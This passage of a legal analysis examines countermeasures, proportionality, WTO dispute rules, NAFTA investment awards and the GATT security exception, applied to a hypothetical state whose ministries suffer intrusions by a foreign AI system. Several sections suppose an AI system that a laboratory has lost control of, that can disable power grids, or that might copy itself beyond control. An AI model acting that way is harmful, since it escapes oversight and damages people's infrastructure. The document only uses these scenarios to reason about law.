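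The International Law Commission drew on this reasoning for the conditions in Articles 49 to 53 of its 2001 articles. Courts often refer to the articles as a whole. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2023) records 453 instances, up to January 2022, in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the articles or to earlier drafts.

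The award does not protect a state that takes countermeasures if a tribunal later finds that the host state did all that due diligence required. The tribunal in the 1978 case remarked that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation" towards others, but the Commission pointed out that France had in fact broken the agreement, and warned that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk.

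Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrongful act, and only to induce it to comply. Suppose the company that runs the AI system is headquartered in a third country, and the claim is that the host government failed to act. The responding state may suspend its treaty with the host, but not its treaty with the company's home country. If it suspends obligations that it also owes to others, for example under a regional aviation agreement, it must answer to those other parties. Incidental harm to other countries is generally allowed. If the suspension bankrupts a foreign hotel chain, the chain's government has no complaint unless it had been promised that the flights would continue.

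The purpose also limits how the responding state should word its demand. Due diligence obliges the host state to take reasonable steps against the intrusions, and cutting the system off from the internet might be enough. A suspension that continued "until the system is shut down" could therefore outlast the breach. It would be safer to demand an end to the intrusions and name a shutdown as the obvious way to achieve it.

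A countermeasure should also be as reversible as possible. The responding state can stop the host's flights and later let them resume. But if it permanently gave landing slots held by the host's airlines to competitors, lifting the suspension would not return them. The Commission considered that irreparable damage could turn a countermeasure into punishment.

Under Article 50, countermeasures may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights, or breach peremptory norms, the few rules from which states can never depart. The human rights limit matters most when a suspension cuts off essential supplies.

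The responding state must still respect the treaty's arbitration clause, even if it suspends the rest of the treaty, because the host may want to use that clause to challenge the suspension. It must also respect the inviolability of the host's diplomats, embassies and archives. Diplomatic law allows it to expel diplomats or recall its own ambassador, but it cannot detain a diplomat or search an embassy to put pressure on the host. Some treaties restrict ordinary countermeasures, as WTO law does, or exclude them altogether, as EU law does between member states, so a lawyer should check the air or services treaty for a similar restriction.

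### Proportionality and the diversion of the Danube

Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. The International Law Commission chose this positive wording because it feared that a negative test, like the one in the 1978 award, might allow too much latitude. A government may therefore need to show more than that its response is not clearly excessive.

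A countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate if it suspends the same kind of obligation that the other state broke. The United States responded to a dispute about flights by threatening to suspend flights. A state whose ministry has suffered an AI intrusion could hardly release an AI system into the host's ministries in return, so it must compare two quite different things, such as damaged computer systems and cancelled flights. The Commission declined to require countermeasures in kind because of problems like this. It observed that such a rule would favour a state that commits outrages its victim should not imitate.

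The International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) concerns the best-known countermeasure to fail on proportionality. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube for electricity, flood control and navigation. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned its share of the work, citing risks to the environment and to Budapest's water supply. Construction at Gabčíkovo, on the Czechoslovak side, was almost finished. Czechoslovakia repeatedly asked Hungary to resume, and warned in October 1989 that it would otherwise start a substitute project on its own territory. It began building the new dam in November 1991, and in October 1992 it dammed the river and diverted 80 to 90 percent of the water into the canal that supplied its power plant.

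The International Court of Justice found that Hungary had broken the treaty, that Czechoslovakia had made the necessary demands, and that leaving the plant idle would have caused considerable financial losses. It still held the diversion unlawful because it was out of proportion to Hungary's breach. Czechoslovakia had taken sole control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its right to a fair share of the water, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Hungarian bank. Having found the diversion disproportionate, the Court did not need to decide whether it was reversible.

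Neither the Court nor the 1978 tribunal compared sums of money. The principle at stake favoured the state taking the measure in the air dispute, but in the Danube case it favoured the target, whose right to the water did not depend on the broken treaty. Landing rights are easier to suspend because they usually exist only by agreement. The assessment could change if the host state were landlocked and depended on flights across the responding state's territory for medicines or food.

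The judgment also lets a responding state make some preparations. Czechoslovakia's building work was lawful until it dammed the river, because it could still have abandoned the work if the two sides had reached an agreement. A government can likewise draft a suspension order and announce a starting date before it commits any breach it has to justify.

### Notice, urgency and the end of the measure

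Article 52 requires the injured state to demand compliance, give notice of its decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. These steps can come close together. In the running example, the responding state has already made most of its demand by sending its evidence and asking for the system to be shut down. It should add a claim for any compensation it wants, then give notice of the suspension and propose talks.

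Article 52 also permits urgent countermeasures without that notice when they are necessary to preserve the injured state's rights. The International Law Commission gives the example of temporarily freezing assets that the other state could otherwise quickly withdraw from the injured state's banks. Grounding airliners is unlikely to qualify, because the injured state could still suspend the flights after giving notice. There is a stronger case for suspending a services treaty if the AI system reaches its victims through cloud services that the treaty entitles the host's companies to supply, because blocking those services at once would directly protect the responding state's networks.

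A responding state does not always have to lift its measures when the host state offers arbitration. Under Article 52, it must suspend them only when the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions. The first condition is not met while the intrusions continue and the host still refuses to act. An ad hoc tribunal does not count until its members are in place, and the duty to suspend no longer applies if the host state doesn't take part in good faith. Even so, a responding state that ignored a tribunal's interim order would weaken its own complaint that the host is breaking the law.

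Article 53 requires countermeasures to end as soon as the host state has stopped the breach and made reparation. A host that disconnects the system but refuses to pay for the damage can therefore still face countermeasures, although the case for severe ones is weaker. If the host has also paid, the responding state could hardly continue them just to obtain an apology.

### Measure 3: suspending the air or services treaty

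This calculation uses invented figures to show how a government might test its plan. Suppose that in the six months since the host government received the evidence, the intrusions have cost the ministry $30 million and 40 companies an average of $1.5 million each. The total is $90 million, or $15 million a month. It excludes losses from before the host knew of the problem, because they are harder to blame on the host's failure to act.

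The host's airlines make 60 round trips a week to the responding state and earn a profit of $50,000 on each, which comes to $13 million a month. The host's services companies earn $80 million a month in profit under a separate treaty.

| What the responding state suspends | Host's loss per month | Loss as a multiple of the monthly harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of the 60 weekly round trips | $4.3 million | 0.3 |
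| All 60 round trips | $13 million | 0.9 |
| The whole services treaty | $80 million | 5.3 |

Either air measure looks proportionate on these figures, particularly since the victims include a ministry. Suspending the whole services treaty looks doubtful. The responding state could invoke the principle that no government may knowingly let a system on its territory break into another's ministries, and the 1978 award would support considering this principle when judging proportionality. But the tribunal had no reliable figures for either side, so the award offers little guidance on whether the principle can justify a loss more than five times the harm.

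Article 51 refers to injury suffered, so the government would find it hard to defend adding harm it only fears. For example, a 1 percent chance each month of a $5 billion outage would add $50 million a month to the expected loss, and suspending the services treaty would then look nearly balanced. The danger could still count towards the gravity of the host's breach, but probably not at its full expected value.

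The calculation also changes over time. If the host disconnected the system but refused to pay the $90 million, a full suspension of flights would cost the host more than the unpaid sum within seven months. The responding state should therefore review the measure regularly and reduce it when the intrusions stop.

In the example, the responding state has a defensible case for suspending some or all of the host's landing rights. It would do better to start with selected routes, as the United States did, and to offer arbitration at the same time. But the whole case depends on the untested due diligence claim. Uninjured states could not safely join in, because their right to take countermeasures is disputed.

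Many air treaties also let either side withdraw on a year's notice, as the 1956 treaty with Nicaragua did. If the responding state gives notice on the day it suspends flights, it has to defend only the first twelve months of the suspension as a countermeasure. But a notice of termination is hard to reconcile with the claim that the suspension is temporary, so the state should say that it will withdraw the notice if the host complies.

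Even a lawful suspension may not change the host's mind. The harm to the victim limits how severe the suspension can be, but the host's decision depends partly on what the AI system is worth to it. If the system brings in $100 million a month, the host may accept losing $13 million in airline profits, and it can ground the responding state's airlines in return. The responding state cannot keep increasing the pressure until the host complies, because the International Law Commission treats proportionality as a limit even on measures needed to secure compliance.

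## The Mexico–US sweetener dispute: countermeasures against trade and investment obligations

A government can withhold more through trade than through landing rights, but WTO members have their own rules for responding to a breach, and foreign investors can often sue on their own behalf. Mexico imposed a tax on soft drinks in 2002 and defended it as a response to American breaches of a trade agreement. It lost one case at the WTO and three before investment tribunals. Measure 4, a special tax on the host state's goods and investors, would probably face both kinds of challenge.

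### Sugar, corn syrup and a panel that never met

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between Canada, Mexico and the United States took effect in January 1994 and opened the American sugar market to Mexico over fifteen years. From the seventh year, which began in October 2000, Mexico could export its whole surplus duty-free if it had produced more sugar than it consumed for two years running. American officials considered this a loophole because Mexico would have a surplus to export without growing any more sugar if its soft drink bottlers switched to high-fructose corn syrup, a sweetener made from maize.

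The two governments negotiated a correction in November 1993, just before President Clinton submitted NAFTA to Congress, but they signed different texts. The *Award* (2007) in a later claim by the American food company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) sets out both. The American letter counted corn syrup as part of Mexico's sugar consumption, which shrank the surplus, and capped duty-free exports at 250,000 tons a year. The letter Mexico signed left out the clause that applied the cap even to a surplus producer. Mexico later argued that the two sides had never reached an agreement and that NAFTA's original terms still applied.

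For 2000/01 the United States admitted 116,000 tons of Mexican sugar duty-free, while Mexico put its surplus at about 500,000 tons. The next year the figures were 148,000 and 650,000. About two million people worked in the Mexican sugar industry, which was suffering bankruptcies and unemployment, according to the *Decision on Responsibility* (2008) in a parallel claim by Corn Products International, another American company.

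Mexico tried NAFTA's procedure for disputes between governments. The two sides held consultations in 1998 and a meeting of NAFTA's joint commission in 1999, and in August 2000 Mexico asked for an arbitration panel. The panel was never formed. Mexico accused the United States of blocking it by refusing to appoint panelists, and the United States denied that it had broken its obligations.

On 31 December 2001 the Mexican Congress approved a 20 percent tax, effective the next day, on soft drinks containing any sweetener other than cane sugar. Many bottlers immediately went back to cane sugar to avoid the tax. Mexico had already tried to restrict American corn syrup with anti-dumping duties, which are meant to offset unfairly low prices, but WTO and NAFTA panels had ruled against them. President Fox suspended the soft drinks tax in March 2002. The Supreme Court restored it in July, finding that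 Congress had meant to protect the sugar industry. This finding later helped the investors who sued Mexico.

### Why the defence failed at the WTO

The United States complained to the WTO in 2004. A panel found in October 2005 that Mexico's tax broke Article III of the GATT, which forbids members to tax imports more heavily than similar or competing domestic products. Mexico did not appeal that finding. It relied instead on Article XX(d), an exception for measures "necessary to secure compliance with laws or regulations" that are consistent with the GATT. Mexico argued that NAFTA was such a law and that the tax was necessary to make the United States obey it. In its *Executive Summary of the Second Submission of the United States of America* (2005), the United States accused Mexico of trying to change the subject.

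The panel rejected the defence partly because nobody can predict whether an international countermeasure will work. On appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body reached the same result for a different reason in *Mexico – Tax Measures on Soft Drinks and Other Beverages* (2006). It accepted that a measure can aim to secure compliance without being certain to achieve it. But it read "laws or regulations" in Article XX(d) as the domestic rules of the country relying on the exception, because the article's examples, such as customs enforcement and patent protection, are typically matters of domestic law, and other GATT provisions mention international agreements expressly. A WTO member therefore cannot use Article XX(d) to enforce another country's treaty obligations.

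The Appellate Body's other reason for rejecting the defence matters more for AI. To accept the defence, WTO judges would have had to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA, or assume that it had, and the Appellate Body saw no basis in the WTO's rules for judging "non-WTO disputes". Mexico had also asked the panel to decline the case so that a NAFTA panel could hear the whole dispute. The Appellate Body refused this too, because a member that alleges a WTO breach is entitled to a ruling.

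A responding state that taxed the host's goods because of an AI system would be in a weaker position than Mexico. The sugar dispute concerned a written treaty that specified tonnages. A WTO panel that will not interpret such a treaty is unlikely to decide what due diligence requires of a government with an AI company on its territory.

### Articles 22 and 23 of the WTO's dispute rules

Under Article 23 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the treaty that contains the WTO's dispute rules, a member that wants redress for a breach of a WTO agreement must use the WTO's procedures. It may not decide for itself that a breach has occurred, but needs a ruling from a panel or the Appellate Body. The Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all members, must then adopt that ruling.

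Article 22 applies if the losing member does not comply within a reasonable period. The two sides first discuss compensation. If they have not agreed within 20 days after that period ends, the winner may ask for permission to suspend trade concessions, for example by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The Dispute Settlement Body must give permission unless all members, including the one asking, agree to refuse. The retaliation may not exceed the value of the trade harm, and an arbitrator sets the amount if the two sides disagree. The retaliation must stop once the losing member complies.

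In the 1978 air services dispute, the United States could threaten Air France first and arbitrate afterwards. For WTO breaches, Articles 22 and 23 require members to go through dispute settlement before they retaliate. The Appellate Body worried that Mexico's reading of Article XX(d) would let members escape these rules by accusing another government of breaking WTO law and retaliating at once. Since December 2019, however, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, so a losing member can often block a ruling by appealing it.

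Even a working WTO dispute settlement system would not help a state that objects to a foreign AI system. A host state's failure to control the AI does not by itself break any WTO agreement, so the responding state has no breach to prove and cannot get permission to retaliate. Lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from this gap.

### Can a member suspend WTO obligations over a non-trade wrong?

A state can arguably suspend its trade obligations in response to a breach of non-WTO law, because Article 23 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding covers redress only for breaches of the WTO agreements. Under Article 55 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, special rules displace the general law only to the extent that they govern the matter. If Articles 22 and 23 govern only WTO breaches, the ordinary right to take countermeasures should survive for other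 wrongs. The Appellate Body did not clearly reject this argument, because Mexico had relied on Article XX(d) of the GATT rather than on the general law. The Corn Products tribunal later read the ruling narrowly, as deciding a question about the GATT and leaving open whether the tax was a valid countermeasure under NAFTA. The tribunal added that a countermeasure can excuse the breach of one obligation while the same act remains unlawful under another.

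On the other side, under Article 3.2 of the dispute rules, WTO rulings cannot add to or diminish members' rights under the WTO agreements. A panel that accepted an unwritten defence would arguably diminish the complaining member's rights. The GATT also lists the non-commercial reasons for which a member may restrict trade, including health, public morals and security, which suggests that its drafters did not want governments to add their own. If any alleged wrong could justify a tariff, exporters could rely much less on tariff commitments. *Soda Pop!* (2006), a trade law blog post, at first glance read the Appellate Body's report as definitively ruling out the use of non-WTO international law.

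The two positions can be reconciled, because one concerns whether the right to take countermeasures exists and the other concerns what a WTO panel will consider. A responding state might have a valid countermeasure under general international law and still lose at the WTO, because the panel would find the GATT breach and refuse to examine the reason for it. A government planning such a tax should therefore assume it would lose there.

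A judgment from another court might improve the defence's chances. The Appellate Body noted that no NAFTA panel had yet decided the sugar dispute, and expressed no view on what would have followed if one had. If the International Court of Justice had already found that the host state breached its duty of due diligence, a WTO panel would not have to decide that question itself. But the Court can hear such a case only if the host state has accepted its jurisdiction, and the panel would still have to find that WTO law allows the defence.

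Mexico could also have suspended a different obligation. In a comment on the case, Frieder Roessler, who headed a centre that advises developing countries on WTO law, observed that Mexico had answered a NAFTA grievance by suspending a GATT obligation. It could instead have withdrawn the special low tariffs that NAFTA gave American goods. As long as the new tariffs stayed at ordinary WTO rates, the United States would have had little basis for complaint under the GATT, and the argument over countermeasures would have taken place within NAFTA.

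### Three awards on one tax

Chapter 11 of NAFTA worked like an investment treaty between the three member countries. ADM, Corn Products and the food company Cargill all had corn syrup businesses in Mexico, and each brought a claim under the chapter, ADM jointly with the sweetener company Tate & Lyle. All three claims led to damages, with Cargill's coming last, in the *Award* (2009).

| Case | Date of decision | Can a countermeasure defeat an investor's claim? | Damages before interest |
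|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 21 November 2007 | Yes, but Mexico did not meet the conditions | $33.5 million |
| Corn Products | 15 January 2008 | No | $58.4 million, set in August 2009 |
| Cargill | 18 September 2009 | No | $77.3 million |

All three tribunals found that Mexico had treated the American companies worse than its own sugar producers. The amounts awarded reflect which losses each tribunal compensated, rather than how seriously it took the breach. ADM had claimed $100 million, according to *ADM v. Mexico*, a case summary by the UN trade body UNCTAD, but its tribunal would not compensate it for profits on syrup made in the United States. Mexico had also required permits to import corn syrup and then failed to issue them, and Cargill's damages covered this too.

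#### ADM: a possible defence that failed on the facts

The ADM tribunal reasoned that Chapter 11 neither allowed nor prohibited countermeasures, so customary law applied. It also accepted Mexico's view that the duty to treat American investors fairly was owed to the United States, and that the investors had only a procedural right to bring a claim. The governments of all three NAFTA countries had taken this position in other cases. If the rights belonged to the United States, wrongdoing by the United States could in principle justify suspending them.

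Mexico still had to show that it had adopted the tax to make the United States comply, and it could not. The law did not mention the dispute, and the records of the debate in Mexico's Congress mentioned it only once, briefly. The Mexican Supreme Court had said that the purpose was to protect the sugar industry, and Mexico's economy minister had said that the law violated NAFTA's investment rules. The tribunal accepted that a tax could serve both purposes, but it wanted substantial evidence from the time of the vote.

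The tribunal also found the tax disproportionate. The United States had allegedly broken obligations on trade and on settling disputes between governments, and the tribunal thought Mexico could have pressed for compliance without harming investors. This reasoning is less convincing, because the tribunal did not weigh the losses on each side and relied partly on its earlier finding about Mexico's motive. But it suggests that a tribunal may look more favourably on a response that suspends trade benefits than on one that removes investors' protection.

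#### Corn Products and Cargill: the investor as a third party

A countermeasure cannot take away the rights of third parties, so the Corn Products tribunal asked whether an American investor had its own rights under Chapter 11 or merely benefited from the United States' rights.

The tribunal decided that the rights were the investor's own. An investor sues in its own name and keeps any compensation, and its government does not control the case. In an earlier claim against Mexico, the American company GAMI had won a point that the United States argued against, which would be odd if GAMI had been enforcing the United States' rights. The tribunal thought it counterintuitive that governments would let investors sue for themselves over rights that belonged only to their state. Mexico relied on the air services award, but that case was between two governments, and its tribunal had treated the rights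 as belonging to the states rather than the airlines.

The Cargill tribunal also declined to decide whether Mexico had a lawful countermeasure against the United States. The defence failed either way because the claimant was Cargill, not the United States.

The Corn Products view is the safer one for a government to plan around. Two of the three tribunals adopted it, and England's Court of Appeal had taken a similar view of investors' rights in 2005, in a dispute between Ecuador and the oil company Occidental. But it isn't settled law, because investment tribunals do not have to follow each other and another treaty may define investors' rights differently. The three NAFTA governments also agreed on what their treaty meant, which is a serious argument for the ADM view. The Corn Products tribunal answered only part of this argument, finding that the practice Mexico cited, such as American tariffs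 on Canadian sugar, did not show agreement about countermeasures against investors.

In *Triangular Treaties* (2015), the international lawyer Anthea Roberts takes a middle position. She treats investors as third-party beneficiaries of a bargain between states, with enforceable rights that the treaty parties can still influence. On this view, the two governments would keep some power to reinterpret or amend their treaty together, but one government would have less support for suspending investors' rights on its own.

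#### Two further obstacles

Mexico would have had trouble even if it had documented its motives better. The ADM tribunal wanted evidence that Mexico had aimed the tax at the United States. But when Mexico claimed in Corn Products that it had done so, the tribunal treated the claim as an admission that Mexico had singled out companies for their American links, which helped to prove discrimination. A responding state that announces a tax on the host's investors as a countermeasure would satisfy one condition of the defence, but if the defence failed, the investors could use the announcement as some of their best evidence of discrimination.

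An investment tribunal also usually cannot decide whether the investor's home state broke the law. The ADM tribunal said it had no power to rule on the alleged American breaches, and that it would have considered Mexico's request to pause the case only if the tax had met the other conditions. If, for example, a carmaker from a state hosting dangerous AI brought a claim, the tribunal would have little authority to decide whether the host government should have shut down the AI system. Neither the carmaker nor the responding state could bring that government into the case.

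### Measure 4: taxing the host state's goods and investors

The tax on goods would breach the GATT. A special tariff on one member's products breaks the rule that each member must treat all the others equally, and a higher sales tax on imports breaks Article III, as Mexico's tax did. Countermeasures are very unlikely to succeed as a defence at the WTO, so the responding state would have to rely on the security exception in Article XXI. If that state gives the host's goods voluntary tariff preferences, as rich countries often do for poorer ones, it could withdraw them with much less legal risk.

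Losing a WTO case would take years and carry a fairly small penalty. The United States did not file its complaint until more than two years after Mexico's tax began, and Mexico repealed the tax only from January 2007, five years after adopting it. The WTO required repeal but awarded no damages for the earlier harm. Mexico told the Appellate Body that the tax had forced the United States to pay attention, and in July 2006 the two countries agreed on duty-free quantities for Mexican sugar. But NAFTA already required free trade in sugar from January 2008, so the tax gained Mexico at most better terms for the transition. A government that feared serious harm from an AI system might knowingly accept a WTO defeat in return for several years of pressure on the host state, though it would still be breaking the law.

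The responding state should drop the tax on investors. It would have no countermeasures defence under two of the three awards, and under the third it would have one only on conditions that it might not be able to prove. Damages also depend on the investors' losses, not on the tax revenue. Mexico's tax could raise little revenue from bottlers who switched to cane sugar, yet the three awards came to about $169 million before interest. The investors may have no influence over the AI system, and if they win, compensation removes much of the pressure the tax was meant to create.

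Ending the investment treaty would not solve the problem quickly, because many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten years or more after they end. The responding state should check whether its treaty excludes taxes or contains a security exception, and whether the treaty gives investors a right to enter the market or protects them only once they are established. If it protects only established investors, the responding state may be free to refuse new investments from the host state, unless another agreement promises access.

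The awards also affect Measure 3. The host's airlines and services companies may own offices or subsidiaries in the responding state, which the investment treaty may protect. Suspending the air or services treaty could then lead to claims by these companies, even if it is a valid countermeasure against the host government. The responding state can reduce this risk by suspending flights and cross-border services while leaving local subsidiaries free to operate.

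## How WTO panels have read the security exception

If the responding state puts a special tariff on the host state's goods, its most promising defence at the WTO is Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception. WTO panels expect a government that relies on it for such a tariff to prove that there is an emergency in international relations. The United States denies that panels may rule on whether such an emergency exists.

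### The text of Article XXI

Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Paragraph (c) lets a member carry out its obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security.

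The security exception's clause on military supplies matters mainly for chips, and China has relied on a narrow reading of it in its complaint against American export controls. A tariff on the host state's ordinary goods would have to be justified under the clause on emergencies.

The casebook *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) prints Article XXI beside the matching clauses for services and intellectual property. The three texts are nearly identical, so a ruling on one is relevant to the others. The services clause covers services for a military establishment instead of arms, and it requires members to tell the WTO's services council about the measures they take. A responding state would use this clause if it blocked the host's cloud companies. None of the three clauses excuses a breach of an investment treaty or an air agreement, each of which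 would need its own security exception.

### Russia's transit bans

The first panel to interpret Article XXI did so in 2019, in a case that arose from the collapse of relations between Russia and Ukraine in 2014, when Ukraine's government changed and Russia annexed Crimea. From January 2016, Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic had to enter through Belarus, with special seals and registration cards. From July, Russia banned the transit of many of these goods unless the destination country obtained an exemption.

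Russia barely defended these measures. It argued that the panel lost jurisdiction as soon as Russia invoked Article XXI, according to the WTO panel's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). When the panel wanted to know what the emergency was, Russia offered a "hypothetical" about a neighbouring country with unrest near the border, refugees and sanctions. Its representative then pointed to a Ukrainian document that mentioned Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

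The panel had to decide how much of paragraph (b) the words "which it considers" govern. They might apply only to whether an action is necessary, or also to what counts as an essential security interest, or even to whether there is a war or an emergency. The panel rejected the widest reading, because the list of situations would then place no limit on the exception. It held that an emergency is an objective fact, which a panel can determine. The drafting history supported this conclusion. In 1947 an American negotiator had said that governments needed some latitude, but that the clause must not let them adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security".

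The panel defined an emergency in international relations as open or latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. The situation must also affect a member's defence and military interests, or its interest in law and public order. Political and economic disputes are not enough by themselves, however urgent they seem to the governments involved.

Russia met this definition easily. The UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as an armed conflict by December 2016, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel said it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency. Russia could therefore rely on the emergency even though the General Assembly had condemned its occupation of Crimea.

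A member decides for itself what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith. The panel understood the term to mean a state's basic functions of protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. A government can't relabel a trade interest as a security interest to escape its obligations. It must also describe the interest well enough to show that it is genuine, and it must give more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict. The panel found Russia's vague answers barely sufficient because the emergency was so close to war.

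Finally, the measure must be plausibly linked to the security interest. It fails only if it is so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly think the government adopted it to protect that interest. If the measure passes, the government alone decides whether it is necessary, and the panel does not consider whether a milder one would have worked.

This test was easy to meet. The panel accepted even those Russian restrictions that existed only to stop traders from evading Russia's ban on foreign food, which was itself a response to other countries' sanctions. That is encouraging for a responding state, because a tariff meant to pressure the host government also acts only indirectly against an AI system.

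### Saudi Arabia and the pirate broadcaster

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and several other countries cut ties with Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorism. Two months later a broadcaster called beoutQ began pirating programmes from beIN, a Qatari sports and entertainment company. Qatar complained to the WTO that beIN could not hire Saudi lawyers to defend its rights and that Saudi Arabia would not prosecute beoutQ. Saudi Arabia invoked the security exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. It refused any contact with Qatar, even during the case, so the WTO's secretariat had to pass documents between them.

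In its June 2020 report, which Weiler and colleagues reprint, the panel followed the reasoning of the Russian case. It found an emergency mainly because Saudi Arabia had broken off all diplomatic, consular and economic relations. It treated the accusations of terrorism as further evidence of how bad relations had become, without taking a position on whether they were true. Qatar objected that a state should not be able to cause an emergency by cutting ties and then use the emergency to justify cutting them. Japan, a third party in the case, also called such an argument circular. The panel's only real answer was that it had relied on several factors together.

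Saudi Arabia said it was protecting itself from terrorism and extremism, and the panel found this interest specific enough. Preventing beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers passed the plausibility test because it fitted a wider policy of ending all contact with Qataris. The refusal to prosecute beoutQ failed the test because Saudi prosecutors could have acted without dealing with any Qatari, and because the piracy also hurt organisations that had no part in the quarrel, such as FIFA and the English Premier League.

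A responding state should therefore be able to explain how each of its measures relates to the AI system. A tariff on all the host's exports fits a policy of applying economic pressure until the intrusions stop, but a tariff on only the host's solar panels, adopted after years of lobbying by domestic manufacturers, would look like protectionism.

### Two findings of no emergency

In December 2022 the United States lost five WTO cases in less than two weeks. Four of them concerned the tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium that President Trump had announced in March 2018. The tariffs were based on a US Commerce Department finding that imports and worldwide overcapacity were weakening producers whose metal the country needed for defence and critical infrastructure (Raja 2022, *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal*).

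China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought complaints against the United States, and the same three panelists heard all four cases. In China's case, the WTO panel (2022) did not find, on the evidence before it, that the United States had acted in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The other three cases ended the same way, including the one brought by Norway, an American ally. A weak domestic steel industry is not a crisis between states, even though the United States may well need its own steel in a war.

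The fifth case is more useful for AI because its panel explained the emergency test at length. In July 2020, after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, Trump ended Hong Kong's separate treatment under several American laws. As a result, goods made in Hong Kong had to be labeled "China".

In *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* (2022), the panel compared the English text of Article XXI with the equally valid French and Spanish texts, which refer to grave international tension. It concluded that an emergency must be "of the utmost gravity", with relations between states broken down or nearly so. It described a spectrum from friendly dealings to a complete break, and thought that most political disputes, even quite serious ones, fall well short of a complete break.

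In other respects this test is broader than the one from the Russian case. The panel expected that an emergency would normally, but not always, involve defence and military matters. The emergency need not be between the two countries in the dispute. The American negotiator in 1947 gave the example of the United States before it entered the Second World War, when a war between other countries already forced it to control its trade.

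The panel accepted that the United States and other governments were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but it found no emergency. The United States still had agreements with Hong Kong on taxation, parcel delivery and air services. It charged the same tariffs as before, and trade continued largely as usual. Congress had excluded import restrictions from the sanctions it authorised. The European Union had argued that there were significant signs of an emergency. Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China* quotes a US trade spokesman who said that the label would stay.

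### An uncontrolled AI system abroad

Even an extreme technical danger would not by itself meet the test set in 2022 by the panel in the Hong Kong case, which said that an emergency must directly concern relations between states. Suppose a laboratory in the host state has lost control of a system that can disable power grids, and the host government shares everything it knows, admits foreign inspectors and works to contain the system. Other countries would be in serious danger, but their relations with the host would be good, so on the panel's reasoning Article XXI would not apply.

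The running example is stronger because the host government knows about the intrusions and refuses to act. But embassies are open, aircraft are flying and companies are trading, so a panel that followed the 2022 report would probably find a serious dispute short of a breakdown in relations. The responding state would do better under the 2019 definition. Repeated intrusions into a ministry could count as a crisis affecting public order or defence, and the 2019 panel did not require relations to be close to collapse. Neither report strictly binds later panels, but the 2022 panel thought the two definitions reflected a similar understanding, so the responding state could not rely on the difference between them.

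The strict test also gives governments an incentive to escalate. *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024), a post on a trade law blog, warns that governments might adopt harsher policies, such as ending economic relations, to show that friendly relations no longer exist. A responding state that imposes one tariff and keeps talking would have a weaker defence than one that cuts all ties. The law of countermeasures, by contrast, favours limited and reversible steps.

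American officials have a related objection. *WTO Reform Should Include Clarification of National Security Exception, U.S. Says*, an article by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, quotes María Pagán, the US ambassador to the WTO, as saying the rulings suggest that a member may not protect itself "until after irreparable damage is done". This overstates the rulings, because relations can break down before anyone suffers damage. But the objection has more force for AI than for steel, because a government that fears a system might copy itself beyond anyone's control needs to act early, while relations are still good.

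The responding state would also need evidence of how the AI system has affected relations between governments. In the Hong Kong case, the panel found little use for a State Department report on human rights because it described conditions in Hong Kong and not their effect on relations between governments. Intrusion logs and safety tests of the AI system could have the same weakness. They would show that the system is dangerous, which helps with the later questions but not with the first.

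| Question | Who decides | Useful evidence in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an emergency in international relations? | The panel | Recalled ambassadors, suspended agreements, UN resolutions, other countries' sanctions |
| Did the government act during the emergency? | The panel | Dates of the intrusions, the host's refusal and the tariff |
| Which essential security interests are at risk? | The government, in good faith | Intrusion logs, and tests of what the system can do |
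| Could the measure plausibly protect them? | The panel, with a light review | A public explanation of how the tariff should influence the host government |
| Is the measure necessary? | The government alone | None |

Some of this evidence may be secret, and paragraph (a) lets a government withhold it. Russia cited that paragraph when it declined to explain itself further, and Ukraine replied that a government cannot use secrecy to avoid its burden of proof. The panel accepted Russia's brief explanation because the basic facts were public. A break-in to a ministry's computers is much less visible than a war, so the responding state should expect to publish at least a summary of what happened.

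### Danger without fault

The security exception depends on a threat to the responding state's security in a time of emergency, whoever caused it. Unlike with a countermeasure, the responding state would not have to show that the host state was at fault, either because the company's conduct was the host government's own or because the host failed in its duty of due diligence. If the host had taken every reasonable step and the intrusions continued anyway, a countermeasure would be unlawful, but the exception might still be available.

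In practice the host's attitude still matters, because relations suffer if it refuses to cooperate but not if it makes a sincere effort. This makes it difficult to act on either ground against a host that tries hard and fails.

Article XXI also carries fewer conditions than the rules on countermeasures. It does not require a prior demand, an offer to negotiate or a response in proportion to the harm. In the calculation for Measure 3, suspending the whole services treaty cost the host more than five times the harm and looked doubtful as a countermeasure. That ratio would not matter if the treaty had a security exception worded like Article XXI and the responding state could show an emergency.

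The two defences can also end at different times. A countermeasure would have to stop once the host had switched the AI system off and paid for the damage, but a measure under the exception can last as long as the emergency does, which might be much longer. But if the two governments repaired their relations while the system was still running, the responding state could lose its defence under the exception even though the danger remained.

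### What a Security Council decision would change

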